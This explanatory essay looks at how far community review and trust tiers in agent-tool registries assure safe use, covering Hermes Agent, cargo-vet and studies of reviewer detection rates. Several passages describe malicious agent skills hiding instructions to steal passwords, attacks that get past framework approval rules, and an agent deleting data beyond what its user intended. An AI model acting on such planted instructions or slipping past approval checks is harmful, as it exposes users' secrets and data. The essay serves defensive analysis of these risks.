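# Community review as assurance for tools given to AI agents

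## What community review checks and what a trust tier grants

Community review is the inspection of software by volunteers, maintainers or other users, none of whom is liable for the result. Open-source projects have relied on it for decades, and people now also use it to decide which tools an AI agent may use. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often without a person approving each step. A tool here means any outside software or instruction package that an agent can use, and strangers write many of them. Users and agents install tools from public catalogues called registries. Many registries sort their entries into trust tiers, which are labels that determine how freely someone may install or use a tool. The software company Docker, for example, separates the official and verified entries in its catalogue of agent tools from those that the community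 contributed.

The question is how much assurance a trust label based on community review provides, and whether that is enough to let an agent delete data or take other irreversible actions.

### A cleanup skill, from author to agent

Suppose a volunteer's database keeps filling up, so she writes instructions for an agent to list the tables that nobody has read for 90 days, delete them, and run a short script that frees the disk space. She publishes these as a skill, which is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in the folder, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and whatever text the author likes.

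She could instead have built an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that an MCP server gives the agent defined operations and inputs, whereas a skill gives it prose to interpret.

Two people read the skill and approve it, and a registry labels it "reviewed". Some weeks later, a user who has never met either reviewer asks an agent to free up space. The agent installs the skill and starts to follow it, logged in to the database with the user's password.

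A permission is a right to act on something, such as reading a file, running a command or logging in to a database. Installing the skill created no new permission. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), installation gives a skill the standing to direct the agent, and the agent brings whatever access the session already has. Here the password happened to allow the deletion of tables, though nobody had decided that this skill could delete this user's tables. This is a destructive permission, meaning a right to delete, overwrite or otherwise change things in ways that are hard or impossible to undo. The MCP project contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, such as adding a row.

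### How the two approvals come about

Most open-source review today happens through pull requests, which let people discuss proposed changes before they are merged into the project. According to *Pull request reviews*, a guide from the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone who can read a project can review a change to it. Reviewers can comment, request changes, or approve, and approval means the change is ready to merge. They don't have to say what they read, whether they ran anything, or how long they took.

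Project administrators can require approvals before a merge. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and if a project requires approval from people with the right to change its files, approvals from anyone else still appear on the page but do not count. So the cleanup skill's two approvals might come from experienced maintainers or from people with no role in the project, and a bare "reviewed" label does not show which.

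Formal inspection was a much heavier process, which *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) traces to Michael Fagan's work at IBM in 1976. A trained moderator led a small team through an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework and a follow-up. The team worked from written checklists and recorded each defect, and nothing passed until someone had verified the fixes. Fagan's process could take up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026).

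Open-source projects dropped nearly all of this in the 1990s. Reviewers on the mailing lists volunteered because they knew the subject or had time, and the maintainer's judgement replaced the exit criteria. Losing the meetings was no great loss. Kamalı and colleagues cite experiments in which people found most defects while reading alone, and meetings made no significant difference to how many defects teams found. Losing the paper trail was more serious, because an inspection leaves a checklist and a list of defects, while an approval can leave no record beyond the approval itself.

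*The End of Code Review* cites earlier research in which reviewers' comments were mostly style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent, rather than reports of deep flaws. This finding helps the paper's case for replacing human inspection with AI agents, but the research predates that debate.

In a paid audit, a client hires specialists to examine a named version of a tool against an agreed scope. The specialists sign a report, with a contract and their reputation at stake. A scanner is an automated check that uses fixed rules or an AI model to flag suspicious tools. It costs so little that it can cover every entry in a registry. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one AI-based scan at about four hundredths of a cent per skill. However, a scanner finds only what its rules or model can recognise.

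Stars and downloads measure interest, and a publisher can inflate them. Even without inflation, they are poor guides to safety. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. On skillsmp, they found signs of malicious intent in 5.8 percent of the listings with the fewest stars, 7.4 percent of the middle group and 6.6 percent of the group with the most. On ClawHub, the share fell from 4.6 percent among the least downloaded to 2.0 percent among the most downloaded, though only those two groups clearly differed. The researchers left out the most popular listings of all and relied on their own company's scanner for the verdicts, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution.

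### What follows from the label

In Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers of the official MCP catalogue tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They remove malware, but they do not remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol explains elsewhere that the registry verifies that a publisher controls the name it publishes under. This helps guard against impostors but does not assess the quality of the code.

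According to Model Context Protocol (2026), most applications that run agents treat installation itself as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions. Li and colleagues call the result a consent gap. The user approves a description of the skill, and perhaps its text at the time of installation, but the skill is then allowed to direct any action open to the agent in every later session, whether or not the user can reverse that action.

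The skill format's "allowed-tools" field grants permissions, although it looks like a limit on them. The skill's author uses it to list tools that the agent may run without asking, and in at least one major agent every other tool stays available. Pandey and colleagues found that 770 of 6,061 skills used the field, and that 59 percent of those understated what their files could do.

MCP servers can mark a tool as destructive, and an unmarked tool counts as potentially destructive by default. That default is sensible, but the server's author writes the mark. The Model Context Protocol reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* warns that applications should never base decisions on marks from untrusted servers.

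### Four readings of "reviewed"

A user who sees the label on the cleanup skill could reasonably take it to mean any of the following:

1. The tool has no serious vulnerability, meaning an accidental flaw that an attacker could exploit.
2. Its author meant no harm. (If she did, it is a malicious tool.)
3. The version that runs is the version that the reviewers read.
4. The agent will use the tool sensibly.

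A person who reads a tool's files can say something useful about its vulnerabilities and the motives behind it, but almost nothing about its versions or how the agent will later behave.

Code reviewers naturally look for vulnerabilities. Suppose the cleanup script pastes each table's name straight into a database command. A reviewer who knows databases can see that someone could give a table a name that the database would run as a command. Whether a reviewer notices this depends on skill and time, and experiments can measure how often reviewers succeed. Some of the relevant code may also be outside the folder. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that used other software packages, 2,830 did not specify an exact version for at least one package.

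Motives are harder to check. An instruction to send the user's password to an unknown address is strong evidence of malice, but a clean file is only weak evidence of good faith, since a hostile author knows that reviewers will read it. In their study of scanners, Yang and colleagues therefore judge intent and harm separately. They call a skill malicious if its author evidently meant to compromise the user, and suspicious if they cannot tell. A skill with a legitimate purpose is risky if its behaviour could do damage, and benign if they find no such behaviour. When they rechecked 157 skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, they confirmed only 95. Since specialists disagree this often, approval from two volunteers is unlikely to settle whether an author meant harm.

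Even if its author is honest, the cleanup skill is risky because it can empty a database. Such cases are common. Among the listings that Pandey and colleagues rated high or critical for what they could expose, 1,306 showed no sign of malice and 315 did. A review that checks only for malice will pass all 1,306.

Reading a tool's files cannot establish which version will run, because that depends on what the registry and the agent do afterwards. The standard remedy is pinning, which ties an approval to one exact version of the files, so that any change needs a new approval. Docker pins the MCP servers it builds itself to a specific recorded state of their code. The skill format does not require pinning. As Li and colleagues point out, the user's approval attaches to the skill's identity, so it still applies if the author, or a thief who takes over the author's account, later rewrites the instructions.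 *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that revised skills change often, mostly in the rules or procedures that direct the agent.

The remaining risk is the agent's conduct. The two approvers read "tables that nobody has read for 90 days" and probably pictured abandoned test data. The user's agent finds a table of tax records that the accountants open once a year, and the script deletes it. This happens even though the script has no bug, its author is honest, and the version is the right one. Li and colleagues state that inspection reveals what a skill contains, but not everything those contents will lead an agent to do across all the requests that users might make. The reviewers also never saw the user's session. This matters because, according to Model Context Protocol, a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and the risk depends on which other tools the agent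 has in the same session.

### Prose as the thing under review

A programming language defines what each line of a program does, and compilers and tests catch some mistakes before anyone reviews the code. A skill's instructions have no comparable checks. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, describe this as the lack of an "oracle", an automatic check on whether a written rule is true, necessary, current or safe. The official validator for skills checks the header and the naming, and the format places no restrictions on the rest. An instruction such as "Clear out anything stale" therefore passes, although its meaning depends on the model that reads it and on what the user has just asked for.

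Harmful instructions can hide in the same way, because they may look like ordinary documentation, as *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes. Scanners that rely on fixed rules are poor at detecting them. In the detector study by Yang and colleagues, one scanner was tested on a set of skills whose attacks were written in plain language. It caught 7.5 percent of them using rules alone and 96.8 percent when it also used an AI model.

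Human reviewers often skip the written instructions in a change. Yang, He and Zhou collected 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files for agents, including SKILL.md files. Only 27.6 percent drew a substantive comment about the instructions. In another third, people or AI reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file. The sample included only pull requests on which someone other than the author had commented, so the share of all such changes that draw substantive comments is probably lower. Security accounted for 1.6 percent of the human comments, including a useful warning at the software project Langfuse that a rule letting Claude run every file-printing command might lead it to read a file of secrets and send the contents to the model. These files guide agents within one project, whereas skills in a registry are distributed to strangers, so the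 percentages are only a rough guide to how registry skills are reviewed.

### Detection rate, miss and false alarm

Suppose a registry receives 1,000 skills, of which 20 have a serious flaw. Its reviewers reject 64: 15 of the flawed skills and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Their detection rate, the share of flawed skills they reject, is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. The 5 flawed skills they approve are misses. The 49 sound skills they reject are false alarms, and the false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5 percent.

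A scanner can avoid false alarms by flagging very little, so the malicious skills it misses matter too. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner raised no false alarms in tests by Yang and colleagues, but it caught only 66 of 886 malicious skills.

In the invented registry, 936 skills are labeled "reviewed" and 5 of them are flawed. Review has reduced the share of flawed skills from one in 50 to about one in 187. Suppose the same reviewers, who catch 75 percent of flawed skills and reject 5 percent of sound ones, receive a batch of 1,000 in which 200 are flawed. They approve 810 skills, of which 50, or about one in 16, are flawed. The label looks the same in both registries. The count also treats every missed flaw alike, whether the skill formats footnotes or holds a database password.

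## Two systems that turn review into permission: Hermes Agent and cargo-vet

A trust label matters only if some rule attaches a permission to it. Two projects publish such rules in detail. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, gives every skill a trust level that affects whether a user can install it. cargo-vet, a tool from Mozilla, stops a software project from adding an outside package until someone the project trusts has vouched for it. Mozilla built cargo-vet for ordinary software, but unlike Hermes's levels, it makes reviewers state what they think the package is safe for.

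### Hermes Agent's four trust levels

The levels, as they stand in Nous Research's *Skills System*, are these:

| Level | Where the skill comes from | Rule at installation |
|---|---|---|
| builtin | Ships with Hermes | Always trusted |
| official | The optional skills in Hermes's own code repository | Same trust as builtin, with no third-party warning |
| trusted | Named outside repositories, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA | More permissive than for community skills |
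| community | Everything else, including most marketplaces, custom repositories and direct web links | The user can override milder scan findings, but a "dangerous" verdict blocks installation |

The level depends entirely on the source. Two skills from the same marketplace get the same level, even if fifty security engineers have read one and nobody has opened the other. Hermes can show the user an outside catalogue's install counts and security audit results, but these do not raise the level. Being one of Hermes's default sources does not raise it either, and two of those sources together supply about 480 scientific skills at the community level.

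People do make a judgement at one point, when a repository is raised above the community level. Every newly added repository starts at that level, and raising it requires adding it to a list in Hermes's core code. The maintainers who accept that change are approving a publisher, and their decision covers every skill in the repository, including those the publisher has not yet written.

The other input is a scan, which checks every skill installed through Hermes's hub for data theft, hidden instructions, destructive commands and other threats. Hermes records the verdict with a fingerprint of the exact files, so the verdict applies only to that version of the skill, while the level depends on the skill's source. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* that the scanner in the version they tested checked a skill's instructions only against fixed word patterns.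 Users can add a second scanner from NVIDIA, but its findings never block an installation.

Users can add `--force` to the install command to install a community skill that the scan has flagged, unless the verdict is "dangerous". Nous Research tells people to use the option after they have reviewed the skill themselves, which makes the user the last reviewer. But the option also works for someone who hasn't read the skill, and one of the documentation's sample commands for installing from a public directory already includes it.

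The cleanup skill deletes database tables that nobody has read for 90 days. Its author publishes it in her own repository, so it enters at the community level. The scanner may well flag its delete commands, since its purpose is to delete data. If the verdict is mild, one careless user can override it. If the verdict is "dangerous", no number of approvals from database experts will change the outcome. If OpenAI copied the folder unchanged into its own repository, the skill would face a more lenient rule.

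There is still a decent case for levels of this kind, because they take almost no effort to apply and cover a skill published a minute ago as easily as an old one. A skill's source is also evidence about motive, since a large company with a reputation to lose is less likely than an anonymous account to plant an instruction that steals passwords. The source is weaker evidence about accidental flaws, and it has no bearing on whether a particular user's tables should be deleted.

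### What the level changes after installation

A skill's level apparently has no effect after installation. Nous Research describes the levels only as a policy for installation, and every installed skill becomes available as a command. If a skill asks for a secret, such as the key to an online service, and the user supplies it, Hermes passes it to the environments where the agent runs code. The documentation describes no difference between levels in how secrets are handled.

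*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked at how eight agent systems, including Hermes, divide up the work of controlling skills. All eight controlled actions at run time with general mechanisms that also applied to actions unrelated to skills. Hermes, for example, has a prompt for approving dangerous commands, but Nous Research does not tie it to a skill's level.

The table does not cover skills that the agent writes itself. By default, Hermes lets its agent save and edit skills freely as it learns from its work, but a user can require approval for each change. Xia and colleagues tested that approval step and found that much of it worked. Rejected drafts left the existing skill unchanged, and a malformed draft failed a validity check even after approval. But when a draft replaced a whole skill, the preview did not show the new text, and approving the draft still installed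 it.

### Audits with a stated purpose

cargo-vet works on packages written in the programming language Rust, which are called crates. It runs among the automated checks on each proposed change to a project. As Mozilla's *How it Works* explains, if the change brings in a crate that no trusted organisation has audited, cargo-vet refuses it.

In cargo-vet, an audit is a short entry in a file. According to Mozilla's *Recording Audits*, it lists the auditor, the crate, the version and the criterion the crate meets. An auditor can also record a violation, which marks certain versions as failing the criterion. Because each entry shows what the reviewer was checking for, it restores part of the written record that open-source review lost.

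Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two criteria that mean the same thing in every project. A crate is "safe-to-run" if a developer can compile, run and test it on a work machine without surprising consequences, such as reading sensitive files, installing other software, contacting untrusted addresses or mining cryptocurrency. It is "safe-to-deploy" if it will not introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that is exposed to untrusted input. Any crate that meets "safe-to-deploy" also meets "safe-to-run".

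Even "safe-to-deploy" requires only a partial review of the crate's logic. The auditor has to understand the "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer has taken over some of the Rust compiler's usual memory checks, and the code that uses powerful abilities such as file access, and judge whether an attacker could manipulate those parts. A crate that calculates tax bills incorrectly could therefore pass.

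Each criterion names a use, so a project can match the requirement to the risk. It can require "safe-to-deploy" for the code it ships and accept "safe-to-run" for a crate that only its tests use. Projects can also define their own criteria. Google's Fuchsia operating system has a set for the memory risks in unsafe code. Fuchsia lets any trusted developer certify the two built-in criteria, but generally reserves the memory-risk ones for a designated group of specialists. A project can therefore take a reviewer's skill into account, but the number of reviewers makes no difference in cargo-vet. Mozilla's *Curating Your Audit Set* mentions requiring audits by several organisations only as a possible future feature.

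### One crate, from refusal to approval

Mozilla's *Performing Audits* gives an example with an invented crate called baz. A developer updates a project, which pulls in baz version 1.3. The check fails because the crate has no "safe-to-deploy" record, and cargo-vet estimates that an audit would mean reading 2,033 lines. Two other crates also fail, but auditing them would mean reading only 10 and 253 lines, since someone has already audited other versions of them.

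Suppose the developer decides to read all of baz. cargo-vet opens the exact package that the public Rust registry distributes, because the code on the project's own page might differ. When she finishes, cargo-vet asks her to confirm that she has audited version 1.3 against the criterion, and she types "yes". cargo-vet then adds the entry to the project's audit file, and the update can proceed. Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, likewise tells its developers to read all of a crate called const-sha1, which had no earlier audit. For another crate, rustyline-derive, they need only compare version 0.4.0 with version 0.6.0, which had already been audited.

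The developer could avoid most of that reading by importing other organisations' audits. cargo-vet searches the audits that well-known organisations publish, and in Mozilla's example it reports that importing Mozilla's audits would cut the review of baz to 17 lines. She would then rely on Mozilla's auditor for nearly all of the crate and on her own review for the rest. Google shares its Rust audits so that different teams do not repeat the same work.

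Mozilla's *Importing Audits* explains that a project that imports Mozilla's audits does not also get the audits Mozilla imports from others. Mozilla's *FAQ* says this is because another organisation may have chosen whom to trust with different dangers in mind. An agent registry that shows somebody else's "reviewed" badge has the same problem, but usually does not limit how far trust can be passed along.

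When baz 1.3.1 comes out, the developer reads only the lines that changed and certifies that they preserve the property she certified before. If a later version turns out to be malicious, she can record a violation.

### How a crate can pass unread

She could also have skipped the audit by adding baz to cargo-vet's list of exemptions, which are crates that the project uses without an audit. The check would then have passed immediately. When a project first adopts cargo-vet, the tool automatically exempts every crate the project already uses. Mozilla explains that developers are busy, and that many would abandon the setup, which otherwise takes about five minutes, if it began with an open-ended reading task. They can audit the exempted crates later.

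That seems right as a way of getting people to use the tool, but it means a passing check on the first day is almost no evidence about the code. Later checks can also pass without review, since Mozilla provides a command that adds whatever exemptions are needed, and describes it as the most aggressive solution. An audit of the changes between two versions can even start from an exempted version, so baz 1.3.1 could pass although nobody had read baz 1.3. Mozilla argues that such an audit still guards against an attack added later.

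cargo-vet also has its own version of Hermes's trusted level. A project can accept every release by a named publisher. Mozilla's *Trusting Publishers* explains that audits are the default because crates come from so many places that a project can rarely insist on trusted authors for all of them. Where it does trust the author, it can skip the separate audit. A related kind of entry vouches for all of a publisher's releases of one crate, and according to Mozilla's *Wildcard Audit Entries* it runs for a year by default. In the audit file for Firefox, published by Mozilla, the developer Paul Adenot vouches in this way for an audio crate, with a note that he wrote most of it and that Mozilla developers reviewed the rest.

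So a pass from cargo-vet can be based on a full reading of the code, a reading of 17 lines, trust in an author, or nothing. This is more useful than a bare "reviewed" label because anyone can open the project's files and see which one applies.

### What "safe to delete with" would have to certify

Neither of Mozilla's criteria would have prevented the cleanup skill in the earlier example from deleting the tax records. The skill could pass "safe-to-run" because it advertises that it deletes tables, so the deletion would be no surprise. "Safe-to-deploy" is about attackers, and there was no attacker. An agent registry would need a third criterion, perhaps called "safe to delete with".

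Part of it would be ordinary review work. Someone who knows databases could read the script and run it on a test database to check that it makes a restorable copy first, deletes only the tables on the list it receives, and does no further damage if interrupted. Fuchsia's rule suggests that only people with the relevant expertise should issue this certificate.

Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult because it depends on data and a request that the reviewer never sees. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of how skills change over time, treats this as a separate job. It recommends eight safeguards for any deployment, including a check on whether the agent should call the skill at all given the current request, which nobody can do months in advance.

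Audits of changes would also work less well for skills than for crates. cargo-vet estimates review effort by counting changed lines, which is reasonable for code. But in the cleanup skill, removing one character turns 90 days into 9, and switching to a different AI model can change what the skill leads the agent to do even if no line changes.

The certificate would also have to name the host application, the software that runs the agent. Xia and colleagues found that the skill format's "allowed-tools" field pre-approves tools in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two widely used coding agents, but had no effect on permissions when they tested it in a third system, Deep Agents. A reviewer who certified the skill's declared permissions would therefore be certifying different actual permissions depending on the host.

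A narrow promise remains, such as that this version of the script deletes only the tables on a list the user has approved and keeps a restorable copy for 30 days. That promise would be useful, but most of its value comes from the copy, and a skill that kept a copy would hardly be destructive any more.

### Tiers that limit what a skill may do

Some researchers want trust tiers to govern what happens after installation. Xu and Yan (2026), in *Agent Skills for Large Language Models*, propose four tiers, each with its own entry requirements and its own permissions:

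| Tier | Checks required | What the skill may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, unvetted | Scan with fixed rules | Supply instructions, with no access to tools |
| T2, community-reviewed | Fixed-rule scan, AI scan and community audit | Use read-only tools, with confirmation from the user; run no code |
| T3, organisation-vetted | Both scans, a trial run and an administrator's approval | Use the tools it declares, run scripts and reach a limited set of files; no network |
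| T4, vendor-certified | Both scans, a trial run, a permission check and vendor review | Use all tools, run code and reach the network |

The trial run executes the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting harm, to find side effects that a scan would miss. The permission check compares what the skill declared with what it did in the trial.

Xu and Yan argue mainly from the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the access it needs. A yes-or-no decision at installation cannot apply that principle, because every installed skill gets the same access. They bar skills in the two lowest tiers from running scripts, citing a survey of public skills in which those with scripts had about twice the odds of containing a vulnerability. They also argue that written tiers at least make the assumptions about trust explicit, so people can test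 them.

Under the proposal, the cleanup skill reaches T2 with community review alone. It could help the agent list the unused tables, but the user would have to delete them some other way. Hermes's community level has no such limit once the skill is installed.

The upper tiers are less convincing. T4 gives a certified skill access to everything, whether or not the skill needs it. A vendor's footnote formatter would get code execution and network access, which is hard to reconcile with least privilege. T3 limits which files a skill can reach but has no separate rule for deleting them. Xu and Yan also report a weakness in T2's confirmation step. In an experiment by other researchers, a user's "Don't ask again" approval of a harmless action carried over to closely related harmful ones. Xu and Yan describe their framework as a proposal they have not tested empirically.

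### Promotion for good behaviour

*SoK*, a February 2026 survey of research on agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues, also proposed a model with four tiers. A skill moves up after reliable use and down after a violation. Xu and Yan have a similar rule. Skills with clean records can gain permissions, while those that make unexpected tool calls or test the limits of a permission are demoted or removed.

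This approach is attractive because its evidence is how the skill behaves, whereas everything else in this section relies on what people conclude from a skill's source or its files. Jiang and colleagues argue that a procedure people have verified in many contexts is more reliable than a plan the agent improvises. They cite a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered the rates by 1.3 points. These results are a good reason to prefer curated skills but a much weaker reason to let them delete things, because the benchmark counted completed tasks and not damage.

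A clean record is also weak evidence against rare failures. Suppose a skill does serious harm in one run out of 100, and the runs are independent. It has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without an incident, so 300 clean runs would be fairly strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a skill that does harm in one run out of 1,000 has a 74 percent chance of completing 300 clean runs. The runs may not resemble the next user's situation either. The cleanup skill could be promoted after running on hundreds of databases that contain no table of annual tax records.

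Demotion has a simpler problem. It happens only after the tables are gone, and it might not happen even then. The cleanup skill deletes the tax records using its declared tool, within its permission and for its advertised purpose. A monitor that watches for violations, such as unexpected calls or tests of the limits, would have nothing to report.

### How eleven frameworks use a skill's origin

Any tier that restricts actions needs the host software to track where an instruction came from. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported on how far current software does this. They examined the code of eleven open-source agent frameworks, including Hermes, and tested each with skills they had written to misbehave.

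Three of the frameworks used a skill's origin to let more actions go ahead without asking the user, and none used it to restrict actions. Once a skill had loaded, no framework could distinguish at run time between actions that came from the skill's text and actions the user had requested.

This part of the study comes from reading the frameworks' code, so it does not depend on which AI model the researchers used. Their attack tests do depend on the model, since they ran only one throughout. The main tests used permissive settings and produced 104 working attacks. Eight frameworks offered adjustable approval rules, which applied to 89 of the attacks, and 31 of those still succeeded under the strictest settings usable without a person present. In some cases the action took a route where the framework never checked the rules, and in others the rules did not cover the action.

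Wang and colleagues recommend that frameworks track a skill's origin all the way to the action. Xu and Yan's T2 could not work without this. When the agent tries to delete a table, the software has no basis for blocking the deletion unless it has a record that a community-reviewed skill proposed it.

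## Experiments on how many vulnerabilities reviewers find

Any tier based on community review, including the second level in Xu and Yan's proposal, depends on reviewers noticing a tool's flaws. Researchers can measure how often they do by giving developers code with known flaws and counting how many report each one. Such a count is rarely possible in real projects, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed.

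### Thirty developers and seven flaws

In an early experiment, published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. The first type lets an attacker run commands on a database, the second lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, and the third lets a hostile website send requests as a logged-in user. None of the developers found all seven vulnerabilities.

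*Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) reports that the effects of reviewers' experience were not statistically significant. An experiment with 30 people could easily miss a modest benefit, so experience may still help. But this experiment does not support choosing a registry's reviewers by their years of experience.

Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to make more false reports, and Thompson gives a correlation of 0.39 between the two. Part of what looks like skill in a reviewer may therefore be a greater willingness to report flaws.

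### A familiar attack and an unfamiliar one

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether reviewers find some kinds of flaw more often than others. They recruited 146 people through forums, chat channels, social media and personal contacts, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed about 140 lines of Java code from a system for managing employees' holidays. The researchers told participants that they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security.

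Each person randomly received one of two versions. In the first, given to 80 people, the program builds a database query by pasting in an employee's ID unchanged, so someone who enters carefully chosen text instead of an ID can change what the query does. This vulnerability, called SQL injection, comes from the same mistake as pasting table names straight into a command in the cleanup script.

The other 66 people got a version that accepts an amount without checking that it makes sense. A user can then benefit by entering a negative number, much as a request for minus five days of leave might add five days to a balance. Both flaws arise because the program doesn't check its input properly, and the same kind of check would fix both. Reviewers could find either flaw from the code on the screen alone.

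Of the 80 reviewers shown the SQL injection, 52 (65 percent) found it, but only 14 of the 66 shown the unchecked number (21 percent) did. Across both groups, 45 percent found the flaw they were shown.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, a warning that reviewers in a registry seldom get. They didn't say what kind it was, and they invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the injection found it, and 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number found that. The other 60 people, 41 percent of all participants, missed the flaw even after the warning, and 45 of them had the code with the unchecked number.

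The participants' explanations help explain the gap. SQL injection appears in textbooks and even in a well-known web comic, and people who found it often said it was common and easy to spot. With the unchecked number, participants had to think of the attack themselves. Eight people who missed it said they had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check whether participants were making an effort.

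About half of the participants found the ordinary bug, but Braz and colleagues saw no significant relationship between finding it and finding the vulnerability, so a good general reviewer may be a poor security reviewer. Years of professional experience also had no significant effect. Participants who reviewed code often did better, as did those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

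Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the injection as the number, with 65 percent finding the first and 21 percent the second. Braz and colleagues describe the injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which compare the people who found a flaw with those who missed it. The odds were 52 to 28 for the injection and 14 to 52 for the number, a ratio of 6.9.

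### Asking for a security review

The warning came only after people had finished a first review. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when reviewers know from the start to look for security problems. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that let people register for a web service.

Every reviewer received a program with the same two flaws. When a database query failed, the program copied the whole query into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break quickly.

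One group received no special instructions. A second was asked to look for security issues and given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same request and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had only the seven relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
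| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Of the 117 people who were asked to look for security issues, with or without a checklist, 84 (72 percent) found at least one flaw, compared with 8 of the 33 (24 percent) who were not asked. The request therefore made detection about three times as likely. The figure of eight times in the paper's abstract is again a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

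Even so, more than half of the people who were looking for security problems missed a password going into a log file.

The checklists made no significant difference, but with about 40 people per group, the experiment could not rule out a moderate benefit. For MD5, a rough 95 percent range for the effect of adding the shorter list runs from 13 percentage points worse to 28 points better. Some participants ignored the list or read it only after finishing their review. A checklist also cannot make up for missing knowledge, and one participant who had one still judged MD5 to be a good choice.

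Registries could copy the successful part of this experiment with almost no extra effort by asking reviewers a specific security question. Without such a question, ordinary review probably resembles that of the group that received no instructions. *SeRe* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a trained classifier to search 373,824 review comments from popular GitHub projects and extracted 6,732 about security, or 1.8 percent. The classifier will have missed some, and many changes raise no security question, but the figure does not suggest that reviewers routinely look for vulnerabilities.

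### Why formal inspection seems to do better

Formal inspection, which Fagan described in 1976, has a reputation for removing a much larger share of defects than these experiments might suggest. But a defect-removal rate is the number of defects an inspection finds divided by that number plus the defects that turn up later, which is different from what these experiments measure.

Suppose an inspection team finds 80 defects, and testers and users later find another 20. The team's removal rate is 80 percent, but if the code contained four vulnerabilities and all four were among the later 20, its detection rate for vulnerabilities was zero. The removal rate also excludes flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which inflates it. In the experiments, by contrast, the researchers knew which flaws they were counting before anyone started reading.

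Vulnerabilities may not behave like other defects. Thompson cites a study of the Chromium browser in which the files with the highest density of ordinary bugs were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities.

Inspection rates come from teams that prepared, met and checked the corrections, while the figures from the experiments come from individuals reading alone. According to Braz and colleagues, Edmundson and colleagues thought that manual review might be impractical because finding a vulnerability can take several reviewers. Braz and colleagues also warn that results from formal inspection do not transfer directly to modern review. Fagan's figures therefore do not apply to a community registry unless it adopts a process like his.

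### AI reviewers on real flaws

Two evaluations from late 2026 tested AI models as code reviewers, using flaws from real software. Every flaw had already got into a project's code, so any human review had failed to stop it. An AI reviewer that catches one adds something useful, but the results cannot show whether AI is better than people at review, because the test sets leave out the flaws that human reviewers did stop.

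Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, gave three models the same 40 changes, each of which had introduced a confirmed vulnerability at their employer, Airbnb. The models received the instructions that Airbnb uses for live reviews. GPT-5.5 found 52.5 percent of the flaws, Sonnet 4.6 32.5 percent and Opus 4.7 17.5 percent. With only 40 cases and one run each, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet could be due to chance.

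When GPT-5.5 and Sonnet missed a vulnerability, they reported nothing at all 74 percent of the time. For Opus, the figure was 90 percent. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus did not open any file beyond the change itself. These tended to be tiny changes, such as one altered parameter, but changes like this also commonly introduce mistakes about access rights.

In one case, both GPT-5.5 and Sonnet flagged the same odd piece of code. Sonnet described it as unconventional, while GPT-5.5 identified that a stranger could use it to perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user. A similar difference separated the human reviewers in the 2021 experiment, many of whom had the faulty line in front of them but did not see the attack.

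Instructions may matter for models as well. Airbnb's prompt for reviewing changes told models to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising noise. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri used a different prompt and had the models search whole repositories, Sonnet found 71 percent of 49 known flaws and Opus found 37 percent. Because the task also changed, the prompt's wording alone may not explain the improvement.

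All three models consistently missed certain kinds of flaw, including errors in business rules, known vulnerabilities in outside packages, and leaks of data that only the company knew to be sensitive. The tax records in the cleanup example pose a similar difficulty because nothing in the skill's files shows that the accountants need that table once a year.

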